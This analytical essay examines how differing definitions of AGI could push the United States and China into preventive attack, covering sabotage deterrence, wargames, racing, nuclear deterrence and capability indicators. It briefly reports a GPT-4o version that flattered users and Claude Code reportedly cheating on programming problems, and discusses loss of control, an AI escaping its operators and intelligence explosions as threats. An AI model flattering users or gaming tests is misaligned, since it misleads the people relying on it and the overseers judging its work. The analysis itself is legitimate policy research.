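Suppose a state would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead, and a loss of 20 if it attacked to prevent that. If its leaders think the chance of a decisive lead is 2%, the expected loss from waiting is 2, so they hold back. If they think the chance is 40%, the expected loss is 40, so they attack. They switch from waiting to attacking when their estimate passes 20%.

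The rule is useful mainly because it separates the things leaders can be wrong about. Leaders don't calculate like this, and nobody could put a reliable number on any of the three quantities. A war between nuclear powers might also be so destructive that no belief would justify starting one.

### One event and two definitions

Two governments with different definitions of AGI could draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a Chinese company unveils a system that does most office work better than a typical professional but can't match the best scientists. Officials in Washington and Beijing accept the same test results and have read the same forecast, which gives a country that alone has AGI a 40% chance of gaining a decisive lead. Officials who count the system as AGI could then put China's chance of gaining that lead at 40%, while those who don't could put it as low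 as 2%.

Suppose Washington defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and China has built one. American officials therefore put the chance of a decisive Chinese lead at 40%. Beijing defines AGI as a system that surpasses the best people at every task, and its officials see only a 5% chance that China's system will reach that level before American companies catch up. They agree that AGI would give China a 40% chance of a decisive lead, so they put the overall chance at 2% (5% × 40%).

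Chinese officials would then misjudge what might trigger an American attack. They would assume that American officials also saw little to fear, so they would not try to explain the system or offer reassurance. They might dismiss an American warning as a bluff. If the United States did attack, they would see it as unprovoked aggression, because they would not believe that anyone could have felt threatened.

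The opposite mistake is also possible. If an American company had built the same system, Washington would think it had just given China a reason to attack, and might put its forces on alert. Beijing, still at 2%, would see no defensive reason for the alert and might conclude that the Americans were about to strike. Beijing could also be wrong about the system itself. If the system did give the United States a decisive lead, Chinese officials would have failed to act because their definition of AGI gave them no reason to.

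A careful analyst would avoid this mistake, because a country's lead depends on what its system can do, whatever anyone calls it. Someone who sets a low bar for AGI should expect less to follow from reaching it. In the example, Washington mistakenly combined its own low bar with a forecast that may have assumed a much higher one. Busy officials could easily do the same if they read a briefing that said "China has AGI" alongside an old forecast about "AGI".

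A shared definition would prevent that error, but it would not help two governments that agreed about what a system could do and disagreed about how much power it would bring. The disagreement about power may well be the larger one.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways of averting a preventive attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, punishment makes its consequences worse for the attacker, and reassurance makes peace more attractive. The table applies each one to the state that believed there was a 40% chance of a decisive rival lead, again using invented numbers.

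| Approach | Change | Expected benefit of attacking | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 20 | Attack |
| Denial | The attack has a 40% chance of working, where success was certain before | 16 | 20 | Restraint |
| Punishment | Likely retaliation raises the cost to 50 | 40 | 50 | Restraint |
| Reassurance | A share in the benefits of AGI cuts the loss from 100 to 40 | 16 | 20 | Restraint |

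Each approach has weaknesses. A country would have to pay for its defences in advance, and a rival could look for gaps in them. Denial also works badly against cheap attacks. If attacking cost 1 instead of 20, even a 5% chance of success would be worth taking, since the expected benefit would be 2. Mueller worries about small or hidden actions both for this reason and because they can grow into larger conflicts.

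Punishment depends on knowing who is responsible, which may be impossible after a covert attack, and on the attacker believing the threat. An explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but rivals also learn from it how far they can safely go. Reassurance is slow because governments judge each other more by present and past actions than by promises. The approaches can also conflict. A country that protects its AI projects thoroughly becomes harder to attack, but its rivals lose any reassurance they had from being able to stop those projects.

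Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, because such talk could raise its rival's estimates of both the danger and the loss. Following this advice would take almost no resources, but the American government has limited control over such claims. Companies that need investment have a strong incentive to promise an enormous transformation, and Chinese officials can read their announcements.

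### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on the fear of a rival's success. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks also led the team that defined AGI by ten cognitive domains, and Eric Schmidt was a member. Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

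Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that nobody could resist it, and that its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would behave well. The rivals would also be in danger if the project failed, because its makers might lose control of the system. They also argue that large AI projects are hard to protect, so rivals would have both a motive to interfere and the means to do it. A state that understood this would have less reason to try for dominance.

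It is hard to say what counts as a bid for dominance, because a company that trains a better chatbot and a government that wants to rule the world could buy the same chips and run them in similar buildings. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the red lines in AI development are unclear and that rivals can see little of each other's work. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis adds that states could not monitor the red lines and that sabotage might not stop a determined rival. He also argues that AI could begin to improve itself and reach a decisive level within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond.

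Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a trigger, "intelligence recursion", which means AI research and development done entirely by AI. They say this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, so rivals would have time to act. They reject AGI as a trigger, calling it one of the "vacuous thresholds" that would not shape a rival's expectations. Hendrycks helped publish a detailed definition of AGI in the same year, so he evidently thinks a term can be measurable and still be a poor basis for threats.

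They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. Governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through regular talks. If all else failed, a state could use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

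Recursion would be harder to recognize than an attack on infrastructure, so the comparison between them is less reassuring than it looks. If a cyberattack blacked out a large part of the United States, everyone would know it had happened, even if they disagreed about who was responsible. Recursion would take place inside a company's computers. A laboratory could also keep one researcher to approve the AI's plans and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

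Sabotage would be an even less reliable signal. In the earlier example, Beijing saw a 2% chance of a decisive lead where Washington saw 40%. If Washington damaged the Chinese project as a warning, Beijing would not know what it had supposedly done wrong. It might retaliate, or hide its next project more carefully, which would leave Washington more uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer part of this well. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their doctrine, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Their proposals for inspections, talks and agreed steps of escalation might make a bad situation more predictable. But Kreps wants much the same measures, and the threat of sabotage distinguishes MAIM from them.

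RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also suggests that sabotage may not require uncertainty. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. In the standard form of this game, the players know all the payoffs, so the sabotage does not result from misjudgment. The result depends on the payoffs the model assumes, so it is a warning about incentives and not evidence of how either government will behave.

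Other RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare against a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This helps when definitions differ, because a country can make itself harder to hurt without deciding whether its rival has AGI.

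### What happens when people play out an AGI crisis

Wargames offer some evidence about how officials might react. In RAND's *Day After AGI* series, participants play senior American officials who must advise the president. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had held 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per session.

The scenario most relevant to how AGI is defined is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six runs. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says that it has crossed a threshold which it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help. The players must decide whether to believe the technical claims behind both reports.

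Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

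This supports the idea that definitions can change decisions, but the players chose their own definitions. Someone who already wanted a tough policy towards China may have preferred a definition that made the crisis look urgent. The game can't show whether the definition led to the advice or the other way round.

Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, tested what people do when they know very little. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from Faster, Please!, describes six sessions in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system that repairs software faster than any before it, and the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove its guilt. The Chinese system might have escaped its operators'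 control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

The players had no reliable intelligence about the Chinese system or about how American models compared with it. Many still wanted to act against it quickly, and several reasoned that the United States had to use its remaining access before losing it. Kreps could cite this as an example of ignorance leading to escalation. But the players also feared a lasting shift in power, and better intelligence might have confirmed that fear. In Robot Insurgency, also part of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They again needed information, above all about who was responsible.

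In a separate game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers say this concern has grown over the years. The attackers seem to have acted because they thought they were losing, which fits Mueller's account of preventive attack at least as well as Kreps's account of ambiguity.

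All these results come from people who knew that nobody would die. In Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, the participants also play only the American side, and the organisers write China's moves in advance. Such games can show what might provoke American officials, but not whether Chinese officials would anticipate that reaction.

RAND has since built a game called Breakwater to study when rivals in the AI race attack each other and how their beliefs about its timing affect them. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the game's findings as initial observations and hypotheses. A more direct test of the problem in the worked example would give two groups of officials the same intelligence report but randomly assign each a different definition of AGI. Each group would say whether it would attack, then guess what the other had decided. If the definitions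 changed the decisions and the guesses were wrong, disagreement over the word would have caused a miscalculation, at least in a laboratory.

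## The view that other dangers matter more than uncertainty

Even if such an experiment showed that different definitions lead officials into mistakes, those mistakes might not be the biggest danger. Two governments that agreed exactly on what counts as AGI could still race to build it, fear a nuclear attack or lose control of what they had built. Several analysts think dangers like these matter more than uncertainty, although they disagree about which is worst.

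### The danger of going too fast

Miles Brundage writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that his argument does not depend on the terms AGI or superintelligence, because people use them to mean so many things. He argues that because AI is hard to make safe and being first brings benefits, companies and countries that compete hard will skip safety work.

His evidence comes from the companies. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. RAND researchers found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out a sophisticated state attacker, although they expected to have extremely capable systems within months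 or years.

Companies may be testing for less time because they have become better at it. Brundage replies that they would then release models with fewer known faults. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. These cases suggest that testing has not improved, but they don't prove it. Newer models have more users and attempt harder tasks, so people might find more faults even if the testing were as good as before.

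Brundage expects the same pressure to reach the armed forces. One result could be a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other so fast that they would do serious damage before anyone understood what was happening. A diplomatic hotline might be too slow to stop it. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not help, because the systems would not have to be AGI.

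Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how a race could weaken safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a more capable one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value, because a test showing that a company's next model will be too capable to control is useless if the company feels unable to stop.

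A race also makes the least cautious developer more important. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a system is about 40%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

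These dangers may still not be enough to make a country hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If neither country races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing would give each country 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the dangers. Even then, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 is more than 3, and 1 is more than 0). Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that one country's restraint can influence its rival's choice. In RAND's model of mutual sabotage, adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

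### What would decide between Brundage and Kreps

Sarah Kreps wants AGI to arrive quickly so that states spend fewer years guessing about each other, while Brundage thinks the speed itself is the problem. The collection's editors write that the answer will probably depend on whether Brundage is right about the effects of competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes openness less likely.

Researchers could compare models that companies released soon after a rival's launch with models released at quieter times. If the first group had consistently shorter testing and more serious faults, Brundage's case would be much stronger. Researchers could also check whether companies published less about their models as competition increased. If so, the speed that Kreps recommends would reduce the openness she also wants.

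The available evidence, such as the unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, favours Brundage on openness, though not decisively. Kreps could reply that governments can learn a good deal without the companies' help by tracking chips and electricity use. Such tracking might show how large a project was, but not how carefully its managers were testing the result.

Brundage's proposal still faces a problem of definition. He wants the United States and China to agree on minimum safety and security standards, check compliance and punish violations, in extreme cases with military action by a group of states. He says such action would differ from a pre-emptive war because the target would have broken well-defined rules. The two governments could do this without agreeing on what AGI is, but they would have to agree on what counts as breaking the rules, and a mistake about that could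 also start a war.

### Why AGI might not cancel nuclear deterrence

In his essay for the same collection, James Fearon challenges the fear that the first country to get AGI could dominate all others. He uses "AGI" for everything from current AI to superintelligence, so his argument should hold under any definition the United States or China might choose.

Until nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed country can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

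AGI could change this only by making possible a nearly perfect defence or a disarming strike, which destroys an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned.

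Nobody could realistically test a disarming strike. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day, but a strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to prevent it. AGI could run better simulations, but these would depend on assumptions that nobody could check.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker has to destroy 200 weapons and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, the overall chance rises to 82%. Without a realistic test, the attacker could not know whether the chance for each weapon was 99% or 99.9%, and even the higher figure would leave an 18% chance that at least one weapon survived.

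The defender has many countermeasures, some of them cheap. Decoys give the attacker more targets to sort through. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, AGI can't predict the choice. Officers can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks and keep random codes on paper. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move some of theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

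Even a perfect missile shield might not stop a nuclear attack, because a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across borders, and a frightened government could try to smuggle small nuclear devices the same way.

Some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a rival's city might preserve deterrence, but its discovery could start a war. Crews could also program missiles before launch and cut off later contact so that nobody could take control of them. But then nobody could correct a mistake after launch, which Fearon admits would be dangerous. Countermeasures also take time to build, and the effort to restore deterrence could lead to a new arms race.

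Rendall and colleagues object that a superintelligence might do things Fearon hasn't thought of. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and people trying to guess what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Rendall and colleagues may be right, but their objection gives officials little to plan with. Fearon says that if people can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy AGI research everywhere.

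He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, and could start working on it without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

### How a mistaken fear could still start a war

Leaders may fear a disarming strike even if Fearon is right that it would probably fail. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that merely believing a rival can locate their nuclear weapons could push governments closer to launching at the first sign of attack, even an ambiguous one.

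Fearon accepts part of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about "reciprocal fears" in a severe crisis. Suppose Chinese officials hear a rumour that an American AI system can track their submarines. They doubt it, but they worry that the Americans believe it, so they prepare their missiles for launch. American officials see the preparations and consider striking first. Chinese officials expect this, which gives them a stronger reason to launch, even if neither side believes the rumour.

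An agreed definition of AGI would do little to stop this spiral. Officials could agree on whether the American system was an AGI and still disagree about whether it could find submarines. Fearon's remedy is to make nuclear forces harder to destroy, which a country can do without its rival's agreement.

### Why leaders might dismiss the threat

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war to stop the other from developing AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to end the rival's programme. Above all, they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity" such as training a new model.

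Mazarr also argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If so, the lack of an agreed definition may sometimes restrain leaders, because an official who wants to attack can't point to a line that the rival has crossed.

Leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to attack a rival over it, but they are also less likely to make sure their own laboratories can control it. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst danger, because it could threaten human survival.

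They also think a state might risk war in some circumstances. In 1962, for example, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba because it feared its rival would gain a decisive advantage. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

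In an intelligence explosion, AI helps build better AI, which can happen through better software, better chips or faster chip production. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to build one generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. The following generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many generations there are. In practice, the process might slow down if good ideas become harder to find or factories cannot make chips fast enough. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this process, though nobody has shown that the later stages would follow.

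### When clear evidence could be more dangerous

Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could remove the doubts that had kept a frightened government from attacking a company whose work looked harmless. Officials would then believe that their rival was about to gain a decisive advantage and that they had only a few months to prevent it.

Whether clear evidence makes an attack more likely depends partly on what leaders already believe. The table compares two sets of ten alarms about a rival's AI, using the earlier invented rule that a state attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of a decisive rival lead. When the evidence is vague, leaders know how common true alarms are but not which ones are true. Clear evidence lets them identify the true ones.

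| True alarms | What leaders do with vague evidence | What leaders do with clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | See a 10% chance each time and never attack | Attack once |
| 3 in 10 | See a 30% chance each time and attack all ten times | Attack three times |

In the first row, clear evidence causes an attack. In the second, it prevents seven attacks on a rival that was not about to gain a decisive lead. Kreps expects states to assume the worst, which is similar to the second row. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to be complacent, which is closer to the first.

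American officials have shown both attitudes. The congressional commissioner Michael Kuiken wanted his colleagues to expect surprises from China, while Trump dismissed warnings about AI.

Import AI points out that advisers who explain to leaders how powerful AI could become may also give them the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely. But leaders who don't understand the technology will be poorly prepared to make it safe.

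The RAND study that the newsletter discusses, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would have seen what the technology could do, so it would have fewer doubts about what a rival could gain from it and could feel threatened without an agreed definition.

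### Turning AGI into power

Many of these fears depend on the assumption that AGI would quickly make a country much more powerful. CNAS argues that this would not happen automatically. In its report, CNAS assumes that AGI is near or already exists and uses what it calls "informed speculation" to work out the consequences. The report therefore offers a way to think about the problem rather than evidence of what will happen.

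A country would first have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard set-up cost roughly ten times as much as paying a person would have.

The country would also have to put the results to use. Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Someone would still have to build the factories, organise production and fit the drones into military operations. This would involve thousands of decisions by people who often want different things. A country with a slightly worse design but better factories might have the stronger force.

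CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects. Some of these could weaken the leading country. The first country to build AGI might also be the first to lose control of it, or to face unrest as machines replaced its workers.

Whether the leading country could dominate a rival also depends on the size of its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The trailing country might also catch up by stealing the leader's model or by training its own model on the leader's outputs.

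CNAS's argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because a system that breaks into military networks doesn't need new factories. A country could therefore gain military power from AGI long before its economy showed much benefit. Fearon allows that if only one side had an AGI that could disable the other's communications and surveillance, that side's conventional forces could gain a large advantage, at least for a while, though he does not know whether this is realistic.

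CNAS also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Governments face different choices in each phase, but they may not know which phase they are in. The arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", because it might happen gradually and inside private laboratories.

Suppose American officials think China is close to AGI and consider sabotage to stop it, while Chinese officials think both countries already have AGI, so they see nothing left to stop and don't expect an attack. A shared definition would help if the two governments had the same information and disagreed only about what "AGI" means. It would not reveal a hidden system or create a clear end point in a gradual process. CNAS recommends that the United States track the resources that go into AGI and several performance thresholds, so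 that officials need not rely on a single sign.

### Where these views differ from the case from uncertainty

These writers still think uncertainty matters. Brundage thinks a frightened state might strike first on incomplete information, and Fearon's reciprocal fears depend on each side guessing what the other believes. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to disagree about the balance of power because AI is hard to count and measure. CNAS thinks governments may not notice when AGI arrives. Like Kreps, they all see some room for the United States and China to cooperate on the dangers.

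Brundage and CNAS differ from Kreps over how much it would help to have better information. Two countries in Brundage's race could know everything about each other's progress and still skip safety tests. Under CNAS's argument, countries could know exactly who had AGI and still misjudge how much power it would bring.

The arguments of Fearon and of Rendall and colleagues also imply that some uncertainty prevents wars. A leader who can't know whether a disarming strike would work has a strong reason not to try one, and a leader who can't tell whether a rival's project is dangerous may leave it alone. Governments would therefore need to consider what each disclosure would reveal, since proof that a project was ordinary would probably reassure a rival, but proof of an intelligence explosion could provoke an attack.

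## Whether the warning signs of AGI can be read correctly

A government must judge from outside how close a rival's AI laboratories are to AGI. It can look up the test scores of the rival's models, estimate the computing power used to build them, find out how long a task they can finish alone, and look for signs that AI is taking over the rival's research. In 2026, AI experts misread or disagreed about each of these indicators, even though the companies concerned published far more than a secret state project would.

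### How quickly test scores wear out

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, though it could use tools, which probably helped.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that their results can no longer be used to compare them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions sometimes leak into the data companies use to train their models. New versions don't stay difficult for long. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined set of 1,000 questions, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it, according to the testing firm Artificial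 Analysis.

If an American agency had decided in early 2025 to treat a score of 50% by a Chinese model as a warning of AGI, the threshold would have looked cautious, because it was six times the record at the time. Yet a model can now score well above that and still fall short of what an employer expects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

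Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that they can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A rise of ten points might reflect a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on which questions the model has just learned to answer. An official who wants to know whether a rival is speeding up needs a scale more like a thermometer's, where each degree is the same size.

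A model can also score highly and still be unreliable. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly. If it has to answer five versions of the same question and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only about 86% of the time.

A government needs to know both what a rival's AI can do at its best and how often it fails. A hacker can repeat a failed break-in until it works, so a rival's ability to attack computers depends mostly on its AI's best performance, and a government that saw only the failures might underrate it. Running military supply lines requires AI that works nearly every time, so a government that saw only the best results would overrate the rival's ability to do that.

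### What computing power can reveal

Computing power, or compute, seems harder to disguise than a test score, because training a large model takes buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. For this reason, lawmakers have used compute as a threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models partly by whether their training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as additions), as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

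On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of his company's compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better training methods had improved the models more than bigger training runs had. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

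Outsiders can't check these figures, but Anthropic had reasons to keep quiet about them, which makes them more believable. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admits that publishing them helps competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has also asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects would bring more of its own models under the rules. However, Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest may have used more compute.

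A fixed compute threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a fifth each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, developers could build equally dangerous models far below it. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would offset about 17 months of such progress, but would also cover many more harmless models. McCandlish says the break-in at Hugging Face already fell outside the rules because they relied on 10²⁶ alone.

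The same error can lead a state to overestimate its rival's chip supply or underestimate its rival's models. American officials who assume that a strong Chinese model must have taken 10²⁶ operations to train might conclude that China has smuggled in far more chips than it has. If they know instead that no Chinese laboratory has enough chips for a training run of that size, they might wrongly conclude that none can have a frontier model.

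A very large training run can also be a false alarm. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI used more data in the first stage of training Grok 4 than had been used for any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Companies' plans don't help much either. In March 2025 Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be "much bigger" (Willison, 2025). An analyst who read that could reasonably have expected most 2026 models to pass 10²⁶.

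Compute is still worth watching. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it to run experiments and produce training data. A rival's total stock of chips therefore gives a rough idea of how much research it can do, but a much poorer idea of what that research has produced.

### How long a task AI can complete alone

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes what may be the best-known chart of AI progress. It shows each model's "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

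To find a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model try the same tasks many times and records how often it succeeds at each. Models usually do well on tasks that take people a few minutes and badly on those that take days. METR fits a curve to these results to find the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might spend only 20 minutes on a 12-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

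METR's figures up to February 2026 come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
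| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours |

These numbers are easy to overrate because a 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, and the horizon shrinks quickly when the standard rises. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. In September, Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra were 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

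The estimates are also least precise for the best models, which matter most to a worried government. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The range was so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR had too few harder ones to find out where it would fail.

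In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways that METR's tasks differ from real work, all of which METR acknowledges. A computer can mark every answer, the model doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, it rarely has to conserve resources, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real research. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

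METR has tried to fix some of these problems. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

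People are likely to extrapolate from a trend this steep. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated the effect of the time horizon starting to double every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings would bring it to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time human work, by the end of 2026. The post considered this unlikely. METR later put the model's horizon at about 16 hours, from which the same seven doublings give roughly one year of work. An intelligence officer under pressure to warn early could have used either figure in a briefing.

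### Signs that AI is doing AI research

Sarma and colleagues consider AI's share of AI research the most relevant sign of a coming leap, since AI that improves AI could set off an intelligence explosion. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data from August to October 2026.

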